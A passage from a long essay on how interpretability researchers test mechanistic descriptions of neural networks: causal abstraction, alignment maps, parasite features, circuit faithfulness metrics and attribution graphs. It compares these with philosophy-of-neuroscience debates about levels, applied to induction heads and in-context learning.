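The choice of source affects whether the test catches a wrong description. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method on a single adding network with the source (4, 5, 6). Here that source would make the AC network store 10 and output 12, so the wrong description would pass. This happens whenever b and c change by the same amount between the base and the source. If the numbers run from 0 to 9, this is true of 6.7 percent of the million possible pairs of inputs. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. The proposed description therefore scores 100 percent on the AB network and 6.7 percent on the AC network.

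Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences were ones such as "every baker eats no bread", and the correct answers came from a known algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. A network based on the transformer BERT got 88 percent of the hardest test questions right and partly matched the algorithm under interchange. An older type of network got 46 percent right and showed no such match. The method could therefore distinguish a network that had learned something like the algorithm from one that had not.

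### What an exact description can leave out

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller theory, in which every simplification of this kind breaks down into three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Its example is a network that finds the larger of two numbers with three neurons. The first neuron computes how much the first number exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't. The second does the same with the numbers swapped, and the third adds the two numbers. The output is half the sum of the three neurons' values. For 7 and 4, the neurons hold 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7.

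To simplify this, one can ignore the neuron that adds, merge the other two, and merge their values into a yes or no answer to the question of whether the first number is larger. What remains is the rule "if the first number is larger, output it; otherwise output the second". The rule is exactly true of the network, but it makes no prediction about what happens when someone disables the adding neuron. (For 7 and 4, the output falls to 1.5.)

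Exact matches are rare in trained networks, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which a researcher chooses how to measure the mismatch and which interventions to average over. One of their examples approximates ordinary addition with a model that adds only whole tens. For 27 + 64, this model adds 20 and 60 to get 80, but the true sum is 91, which rounds down to 90. The simplification falsely implies that digits never carry, so the model is wrong by 10 for the 45 of 100 possible pairs of last digits that produce a carry. Its average error is therefore 4.5.

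A high score also has to be weighed against how much the description simplifies the circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, but not a very useful one.

### Maps that do the network's work

In the AB network, one location held only a + b. In trained networks, a single quantity is usually spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and convert back. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation so that the results of the swaps match the algorithm as often as possible.

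The choice of map can decide the result. Suppose that the AC network has a layer with three numbers: u = a + c, v = b, and w = c, a copy of c that the network never uses. Its output is u + v. Now replace u with a new coordinate, s = u + v − w, which equals a + b. The base (1, 2, 3) gives u = 4, v = 2, w = 3 and s = 3, and the source (4, 5, 7) gives s = 9. If we replace the base's s with 9 and convert back, u becomes 9 − 2 + 3 = 10 and the output is 10 + 2 = 12, as the proposed description predicts. The prediction is correct for every pair of inputs, so the claim that the network stores a + b scores 100 percent, although the network adds a to c.

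Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove much more generally that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The most important is that every layer keeps all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can then recover the base and source inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to a state that produces this answer, so the network only reads out the result.

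The AC network shows why the condition matters. Without the leftover copy, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 2) produce the same two numbers, 4 and 2. The proposed description predicts different outputs for them after a swap, so no map could make the description fit. Sutter and colleagues argue that real transformers almost always keep this information, at least before training and if rounding is ignored.

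The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments the maps also worked on networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues used the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, with an algorithm whose one intermediate quantity is whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100 percent accuracy. In a simpler task, the most flexible maps scored over 80 percent on small untrained networks. A test that an untrained network can pass does not show what a network has learned or that two trained networks share a mechanism.

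The maps did not always succeed. In the simpler task, one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent, roughly chance, probably because the maps were still too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

### Thousands of descriptions for one network

Flexible maps are only part of the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to compute "a or b" and "a and b" and check that only the first is true. Another is to compute "a but not b" and "b but not a" and check that one of them is true.

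They first looked for circuits, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, by running every possible part of the network on its own. Of these parts, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step that fits its activations, and found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for places in the network that pass the interchange test. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

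When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in language models, though they think someone would have to show why.

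*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* defines an interpretation as an abstraction, but this definition does not guarantee that an interpretation is unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) adds that even if a simple and a complex model agree exactly under corresponding interventions, this does not show where the complex model represents each quantity in the simple one. To show that, a researcher has to assign each quantity its own block of variables in the complex model.

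This makes it too easy to find the same mechanism in two networks. If each network has thousands of acceptable descriptions, a researcher who looks for a particular one will often find it in both. It is just as easy for two teams to disagree about the same network, since their different descriptions can both pass the test.

### Simple maps, new inputs and other remedies

The most common remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations or other linear functions. Some evidence suggests that this helps. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps. A complicated map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, whereas a linear map's success rose roughly in step with the model's. In the AC network, no rotation makes the wrong description fit, because the change of coordinates needed to do so skews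 the axes.

But a network may represent some quantities in ways that no simple map can recover, so Geiger and colleagues do not assume linearity in their theory. They treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between simple maps, which may miss real mechanisms, and flexible maps, which find mechanisms everywhere.

Even linear maps can make a wrong algorithm appear to describe a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an ungrammatical algorithm that uses a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". A Pythia model with a billion weights does not follow this algorithm, but its activations contain one direction that separates men from women and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation linked the two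 directions, so that swapping the gender changed the verb, even in test sentences outside the training set. The paper calls such a link a parasite feature. The leftover copy of c in the AC network allows the same kind of link.

Sutter and colleagues also found a parasite feature that, unlike the rule about verbs, researchers could easily mistake for a mechanism. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the last digits, and a language model might plausibly do the same. If it does, replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rotations could not find this carry value, but the slightly more flexible map could. When the researchers deleted the two activation dimensions that the map had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. They note that this is strong evidence,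 but not proof, that the model hardly needed those dimensions, since other components may have made up for the loss. The same method could also add or subtract numbers other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

Another remedy is to test a description on new inputs. In the name task, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. It failed, which showed that it had memorized its examples. The parasite features passed such a test because the separate directions they combine exist in the model and respond to new sentences too. Testing on new inputs therefore catches memorization but not the linking of two unrelated parts of a network. Better checks for that are deleting the supposed feature and measuring the two directions separately. In ordinary agreement between a plural subject and its verb, the direction that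 separates the inputs also changed the output, whereas in the parasite features the two directions were at right angles.

One could also deny that a network needs a single correct description. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motions in different terms and make identical predictions. If a description lets an engineer predict and control a network, it may not matter that other descriptions would too. This view is reasonable for someone who works with one network, but it is less helpful for extending a description to another, because descriptions that agree about one network can disagree about the next.

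For that purpose, it helps to leave as little freedom as possible in fitting the description to the second network. A researcher can fix the algorithm, the type of map and the experiments in one network, then apply them to another without searching again. Prakash and colleagues came close to this when they tested the same 72 heads from Llama-7B in its fine-tuned versions. An untrained network of the same design is a useful control, since its score can't result from anything the network learned.

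### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of heads usually report its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour. The 87 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for the name circuit is such a score:

faithfulness = lead of the right name with only the circuit intact ÷ lead in the full model

To test a circuit on its own, researchers must replace the output of the rest of the network, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much the result depends on the replacement. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three different names. They could instead have used the output from a single such sentence, or zeros. Researchers can also replace whole heads or only particular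 connections between heads, at every word or only at some. Seven circuit studies that Miller and colleagues compared used seven different combinations of these choices.

With other methods, the same circuit scored above 100 percent, meaning it favored the right name more strongly than the full model does, or below 0, meaning it favored the wrong name. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections at specific words, a method they think fits the original hypothesis best, the median score was well over 100 percent. Wang and colleagues might have included different heads if they had started with one of these methods.

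Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose that the full model's lead is 4 points on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. The average leads are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit scores 89 percent. But the scores for the two sentences are 75 and 200 percent, which average 138 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and the other order gives their circuit a much higher score. The scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's lead was close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and all of the sentences come from the same 15 templates.

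A small transformer that engineers compiled from a program, rather than trained, shows why no single method of replacing activations is correct. The transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections runs directly from the input text to an attention head, and the model uses this connection only for the position of each character. The connection looks unnecessary if a researcher replaces its activations with those from another text, because the positions stay the same, but it looks essential if the researcher replaces them with zeros, which removes the positions. Similarly, Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the name circuit should include the step of deciding that a name comes next, and averages if the researcher wants to know only how the model picks the name. In the terms Craver and Kaplan use for explanations, the replacement fixes the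 contrast that the circuit explains. Circuits that explain different contrasts may differ even if the networks are identical.

Comparing circuits across networks adds further choices, such as how to break ties between equally important components. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had kept 75 percent of the weights at zero. For each model, they listed the ten most important attention heads, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The result was 0.67, equivalent to eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken the ties by head number, which is arbitrary. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, equivalent to about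 half a shared head. With 1,024 heads in each model, two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.005.

The ranking of training conditions by circuit size, however, stayed the same when Sheng and Fu extracted the circuits in different ways. They note that this does not show that the methods recovered the same components. They recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, and how much overlap chance would produce. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell whether an overlap of 0.16 between two circuits exceeds chance. In Sheng and Fu's comparison of groups of connections, chance alone gave 0.155.

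### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe larger models one prompt at a time. They train a substitute for a model's MLPs, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. On its own, the substitute predicts the same next word as the model for only about half of prompts. So for each prompt they add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the MLP's output minus the substitute's. They also copy the attention patterns from the model's run. The corrected substitute then reproduces the model's output exactly for that prompt.

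An attribution graph shows how much each word of the prompt, each active feature and each error term contributes to later features and to the prediction. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes and connections that contribute little. They then group similar features by hand and check the main steps by changing features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model does. The published examples are therefore not a representative sample of its computations. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. In the name circuit, most of the computation goes into steering the name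 movers towards "Mary", and a graph of this kind would show "Mary" arriving at the end of the sentence but not why the heads attended to it.

### Omissions and distortions

The losses in these descriptions have different costs. An abstraction makes no prediction about what it leaves out, while an idealization can make wrong predictions. Some losses can be either, depending on what a researcher claims:

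| What the description loses | Abstraction | Idealization |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and values merged or ignored | If every interchange still matches | If some don't, as when a model of addition has no carries |
| Heads outside the name circuit | If the circuit is a list of important heads | If it stands for the whole mechanism, since it recovers 87 percent of the lead |
| Sentences outside the 15 templates | If the description names the templates | If the templates stand for all sentences with an indirect object |
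| Neurons replaced by a substitute's features | No | Yes, since the model does not compute with these features |
| Error terms in an attribution graph | If the graph shows them as unexplained | If the reader treats the remaining features as complete |
| Pruned features and the causes of attention | Yes, if the graph does not claim to be complete | If they are assumed to have no effect |

Like a box with a question mark in a mechanism sketch, an error term marks where knowledge is missing, but it also gives the size of the gap. This size is useful for comparing models, because two models can have matching features in their graphs while much of each prediction passes through error terms, and the unexplained parts may have nothing in common.

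## Joining levels without a single theory

Most descriptions of circuits stay at one level, such as attention heads or features. A fuller account would connect those parts to the behaviour they produce and to the training that formed them. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for much longer, because some study memory in whole animals and others in single molecules. The philosopher Carl Craver, who helped propose the definition of a mechanism in 2000, thinks neuroscientists can join these findings without deriving one theory from another.

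### Memory at four levels

Nerve cells signal to one another at synapses, where the sending cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. In a typical experiment, researchers stimulate the sending cells with a single pulse and measure the receiving cells' response. They then apply a rapid burst of pulses and repeat the single pulse. The response is now larger, and it can stay that way for hours, days or weeks. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation (LTP), and many of them think it helps animals form memories.

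Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, sorts research on spatial memory into four levels. At the top level, a mouse learns the location of a platform hidden under the surface of a pool. One level down, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, forms a map of the surroundings. Below that, synapses in the hippocampus undergo long-term potentiation, and the bottom level contains the molecules that produce it. Each level consists of working parts of the one above.

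The best-understood molecule is the NMDA receptor, which sits on the receiving cell. When the sending cell releases the chemical glutamate, the receptor changes shape and exposes a pore, but magnesium ions block it while the receiving cell is at rest. If that cell is depolarized, the magnesium leaves and calcium flows in. The calcium starts a chain of reactions that adds other receptors or makes them more sensitive. The NMDA receptor therefore detects when both cells are active at once. Craver calls this account a sketch because the later steps were still uncertain.

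What researchers find at each level limits what can be true at the others:

| Level | Finding | What it implies for other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A patient known as H.M., whose hippocampus surgeons had removed, could not remember new events but kept his skills | A mechanism in the hippocampus need not explain memory for skills |
| Hippocampus | Some cells fire only when a rat is in a particular place | Changes in synapses should help to form a map |
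| Synapses | LTP fails if an experimenter holds the receiving cell's voltage steady during the burst | Some molecule must respond to activity in both cells |
| Molecules | Without NMDA receptors, mice lack normal LTP | Other molecules cannot easily replace this one |

On the classical account of reduction, a scientist derives the laws of one theory from those of a more basic one. Physicists come close when they derive the gas law from the motion of molecules. Nobody has used the chemistry of the NMDA receptor to derive how many trials a mouse needs to find a platform. Craver argues in *Beyond reduction* (2005) that researchers in different fields instead add constraints to a shared description of a multilevel mechanism. A constraint is a finding that rules out some possible mechanisms or makes others more likely. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver called the result the mosaic unity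 of neuroscience. Each field contributes tiles to one picture, and no field's theory has to follow from another's.

Craver describes three experimental strategies that connect the levels, each with its own weakness. The first is to have the whole animal do something and observe one of its parts. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found place cells by recording from the hippocampus of rats moving through a maze. Their recordings do not show that rats need the cells to navigate, since something else could cause both the cells' activity and the navigation.

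Another strategy is to disable a part. In 1996 researchers deleted a gene for the NMDA receptor in one region of the mouse hippocampus. Synapses there no longer showed LTP under normal conditions, the place cells responded to larger and less distinct areas, and the mice swam around the pool at random. But deleting a gene may also harm cells in ways unrelated to LTP, so in 1999 another group strengthened the part instead, giving adult mice more receptors of a type common in young mice. These mice learned faster and remembered longer, which is hard to explain as a side effect of damage.

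The evidence comes from several species, however. H.M. was human, the place cells were recorded in rats, the classic LTP experiments used rabbits, and the genes were altered in mice. Anyone who joins these findings into one mechanism assumes that mammals share it, and a similar assumption was only partly right for the circadian clock.

Research on LTP did not start from a shared theory of memory either. According to Craver (2003), in *The Making of a Memory Mechanism*, physiologists had produced LTP-like effects since the 1950s, at first as a laboratory tool, although the usual story is that Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo set out to test whether synapses in the hippocampus could store information and published their results in 1973. The physiologists studied the hippocampus because of its role in epilepsy and because it was a convenient model of the cortex. Some researchers later equated the strengthening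 of synapses with learning, and others treated it as a model of learning. By 1973 a third idea, that LTP is one component of a memory mechanism, had given fields with different aims and techniques a common framework. The framework's success in attracting these fields doesn't show that it is correct, and some neuroscientists still doubted that LTP occurs in a normally working brain.

### Going straight to the molecules

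The philosopher John Bickle, who calls his position ruthless reductionism, thinks that explanations can often go from molecules to behaviour and skip the levels in between. In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, Bickle (2021) argues from experiments on CREB, a protein that switches genes on in nerve cells. Mice without two forms of CREB did normally on tests of short-term memory but badly on long-term versions of the same tests. The researchers therefore called CREB a component of memory consolidation, the process that makes memories last. They didn't say that CREB affects only synapses, which in turn affect the hippocampus. Bickle concludes that the molecular pathway is enough to explain this behaviour, though he doesn't deny that cells and brain regions exist or help to explain other things.

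Bechtel replies that molecules explain how individual neurons work, and that someone who ignores the other levels will credit too much to the one molecule in the experiment. Geneticists made this mistake when they claimed that finding a gene that affects a trait was enough to explain it. Craver adds that without looking at higher levels, a researcher cannot tell which of the many molecular events in a cell are relevant to memory.

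Some of the experiments Bickle describes support these replies. In one, researchers used an inserted gene to weaken a pathway that activates CREB in the forebrains of mice. The mice had trouble with a kind of long-term memory that depends on the hippocampus, but not with one that depends on the amygdala, perhaps because the gene was less active in the amygdala. To interpret this difference, the researchers had to know which brain region each kind of memory depends on.

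In another study, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues raised CREB activity in about 15 percent of the cells in part of the amygdala and trained mice to fear a sound. Such training usually recruits about 25 percent of the cells, so by chance about 4 percent (0.15 × 0.25) should have been in both groups. But the altered cells were three to four times as likely as the others to be active when the mice remembered the sound. Killing the altered cells after training erased the memory, while killing a similar number of random cells did not. The researchers inferred that the cells with the most CREB activity during learning tend to store the memory. This finding would be hard to state without referring to both molecules and cells.

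Bickle's descriptive claim is better supported. Many neuroscientists look for direct links between molecules and behaviour, and others work through the levels, as Bechtel's examples show. Bickle sees no reason why a field with such varied members should agree on one way to integrate its results.

### Do the pieces fit?

Sullivan (2009), in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, objects to both Bickle and Craver that results can constrain each other only if they are about the same thing, and results from different laboratories may not be. In one experiment on CREB, an adult mouse spent two minutes with an unfamiliar young mouse and met it again 24 hours later. Normal adults inspected the young mouse less the second time, but mutants inspected it as much as before, and the researchers concluded that the mutants had not remembered it. Another laboratory might change the delay, the length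 of the meeting or the handling, often for reasons peculiar to that laboratory. Both laboratories would use the same name for what they studied, but they might not have studied the same process. The same problem arises with LTP, which researchers produce with many different patterns of stimulation.

The 1996 experiments avoid part of this difficulty because researchers tested mice with the same deleted gene at all four levels. They still had to assume that the LTP they produced in brain tissue also occurs in a mouse learning to find a platform.

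Stinson agrees with Craver that researchers can integrate findings from different levels, but expects the result to look more like a much-patched garment than a mosaic. Psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval. Neuroscientists searched the hippocampus for a mechanism for each but mostly found other things, such as place cells. Later studies also blurred the line between short-term and long-term memory. In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that psychologists should change their model of memory if brain research contradicts its divisions. Psychologists have kept the model because it still works for many purposes. For example, it suggests ways to help patients remember a therapist's advice, such as grouping it into a few meaningful chunks.

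This is good evidence that the parts in a useful psychological model need not correspond to parts of the brain, but it is weaker evidence against constraints, because neuroscientists did learn something about the hippocampus from the search. Researchers can use this kind of integration to find which descriptions do not match, and then decide whether the mismatch matters for their purpose.

In *Integrating cognitive (neuro)science using mechanisms*, Miłkowski (2016) changes Craver's definition of constraint because an idealized model may match no possible mechanism, and then it cannot narrow down the possible ones. He instead treats constraints as relations between descriptions. One description constrains another if some virtue of the first, such as its accuracy, affects how much the second has that virtue. The weakest constraint is that both descriptions can be true together, but Miłkowski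 points out that two models can meet it without being integrated.

### A flat unity

Levy thinks even a complete mosaic would be too modest an ideal, because it could unify everything known about spatial memory without connecting it to vision or movement. In *The unity of neuroscience* (2016), Levy proposes what he calls a flat view, in which unity comes from abstract patterns that recur across the nervous system. These include network motifs, which are small patterns of connection, and canonical computations, which many parts of the brain carry out.

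One such computation is normalization, in which a cell's response is its input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to a group of cells. If the constant is 1, the cell's input is 8 and the total is 15, the response is 8/16 = 0.5. If every input doubles, the response is 16/31, about 0.52, so the cell signals how strong its input is relative to the others. Neuroscientists have used this formula for the fruit fly's sense of smell and for the visual cortex of mammals. Cells in the two systems may do the division in different ways.

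In the terms used for mechanisms, normalization is a schema with a wide scope. Levy's flat unity therefore extends the account of one pattern to more systems, while Craver's mosaic adds levels to the account of one system. The two ideals are compatible, but the flat one leaves out detail, as abstractions usually do. For example, a neurologist who knows that a brain region normalizes its inputs still doesn't know which drug would disturb that process.

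### Laws of training and a logic of inference

Two papers from 2026 recommend ways to unify knowledge about neural networks that resemble these ideals. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve other researchers argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of training is emerging. They compare it to mechanics in physics. A physical object moves through space under forces, and a network's weights move through the space of possible weights under the corrections that training applies. They cite five lines of evidence:

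- simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly;
- limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks;
- simple empirical laws, such as those relating a network's error to its size;
- methods for separating the effects of settings such as the size of each training step;
- behaviours that recur across many kinds of network.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to start from first principles, make numerical predictions and describe how training, internal representations and performance are related. They also want it to leave out most detail, since a map as large as the world would be useless. They expect it to relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology, and to support the study of individual mechanisms, not replace it.

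Hu and colleagues offer a procedure, rather than a theory, for building up knowledge of mechanisms. The researcher chooses a level to study, then checks whether the network uses a piece of information or merely contains it. In human vision, for example, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people classify the object. The researcher then finds out what each component does and how the components depend on one another.

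An experiment on mice shows why the last step is separate. While a mouse waits to make a movement, areas in both halves of its brain hold a plan for the movement. When researchers briefly silenced these areas in one half, activity there soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both halves, activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either half could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other, which a list of the areas involved would not have revealed.

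Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across seeds, tasks and models, and using the result to reconsider the original choice of level. For example, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different features that still span the same directions overall. A researcher who finds this should describe the directions instead of the features. The procedure resembles Craver's practice of looking up and down from a component, but adds a search for how widely a finding holds. Hu and colleagues base their case for it on earlier studies and don't test whether researchers who follow it do better.

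### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. It is a useful test for these programmes because researchers have studied it through behaviour, attention heads and training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argued in 2022 that most in-context learning might be due to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it.

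That paper measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. A model that uses earlier text should predict later tokens better. But the difference can also grow for other reasons. Disabling most heads other than induction heads increased it, probably because the damaged models could no longer predict some tokens in the ordinary way, leaving more for in-context learning to contribute.

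People more often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model sees a few examples of a task and then completes a new example. Given "hot, cold; big, small; up," a model should continue with "down". This answer does not occur earlier in the prompt, so an induction head can't copy it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer tell what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact examples and measured how much more likely this made the right answer.

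Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each, they disabled the top 1 to 20 percent of heads of one type by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested few-shot learning on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function vector heads reduced performance more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also reduced performance somewhat, but the two types overlap slightly, and heads of one type tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other. When the top function vector heads were left intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion weights reduced performance about as much as disabling random heads. Earlier studies therefore probably attributed to induction heads effects that came from heads with both functions.

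The older measure gave nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads reduced the difference between early and late tokens more than disabling function vector heads did, though by a smaller margin as models grew. A third measure is how well a model copies a repeated sequence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes a test of eight small models. Disabling the strongest induction head clearly harmed copying in three of them and had little or no clear effect in the GPT-2 models. Disabling the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater harm.

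| Measure | Effect of disabling induction heads | Effect of disabling function vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | In large models, about the same as disabling random heads | Large drop |
| Late tokens compared with early ones | Larger drop in most models above 345 million weights | Smaller drop |
| Copying a repeated sequence | Clear harm in three of eight small models | Not tested |

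This is Sullivan's problem in a neural network, since two laboratories used the same name for the results of different procedures. It is easier to solve here because Yin and Steinhardt could run both procedures on the same models. Once they had separated the two meanings of the name, the behaviour constrained the account of the heads.

The split between the two measures also holds in newer models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models with 36 layers of computation, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary model, one grew from four layers by copying blocks of its own layers and then training the copies separately, and one applied a single block of eight layers twice. In all three, disabling function vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than disabling induction heads did,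 and disabling induction heads did more to reduce the gain on later tokens. But the grown and looped models depended on induction heads more than the ordinary one did.

The grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original four layers, and ten of the twelve came from two of those four, so they count as at most four separate cases. The looped model gained more from earlier text than the ordinary model but still predicted worse throughout, which is another example of how the older measure can mislead.

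The order in which heads form during training also constrains the account. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so function vector heads cannot explain the start of the improvement. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a step toward the more complex function vector mechanism, although some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

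They also take the growing gap between large and small models as evidence against strong versions of universality. The heads occur in models of every size they studied, but their contribution to few-shot learning changes with model size. A schema of the induction circuit can therefore have a wide scope even if the claim that this circuit produces few-shot learning does not.

### Do a mosaic and a general theory compete?

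Two studies from late 2025 show what a general theory could add. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found a simple equation that uses the number of texts in each training step and the length of each text to predict when induction heads form. Model size does not affect the timing. Whether the heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur in the training data and how reliably the second token follows the first.

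In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues proved that training a modified transformer on a minimal task confines its weights to a 19-dimensional space. They found that only three of these dimensions matter for the emergence of an induction head. For long inputs, the time the head takes to emerge grows roughly with the square of the input length.

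These results explain why separately trained networks end up with the same kind of head, which circuit studies leave open. They do not show what the heads contribute to a finished model. A model's size affects how important the heads are for few-shot learning but not when they form. These two findings are compatible, but neither follows from the other.

By Miłkowski's standard, that makes them compatible but not yet integrated. The evidence from Pythia connects them more closely. The models' shared batch size was already one possible reason why their heads form at similar times, and the equation makes that explanation more likely for induction heads. Here a general law changes how strongly a finding about circuits supports a conclusion, just as a finding about one brain region can change the interpretation of an experiment on molecules.

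Muşat and colleagues' result is harder to fit into a mosaic as Craver first defined it. Their proof concerns a modified transformer that no released language model uses, so it describes none of the mechanisms the mosaic is meant to represent. In Miłkowski's version, the result can still serve as a constraint if someone shows how closely ordinary transformers follow the same path.

A general theory would compete with the mosaic only if someone claimed that it makes the levels in between unnecessary, as Bickle does for molecules. Simon and colleagues do not claim this. That claim would currently be hard to defend for in-context learning, because function vector heads, which matter most for few-shot accuracy in the models tested, appear in neither the equation nor the proof.

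Yin and Steinhardt propose suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop, which could connect the two kinds of knowledge. So far, researchers have mostly disabled heads in finished models. Similarly, some researchers removed NMDA receptors from mice only after the animals had developed normally. Such experiments show what an adult brain or a finished model needs in order to work, but not what it needed in order to develop.
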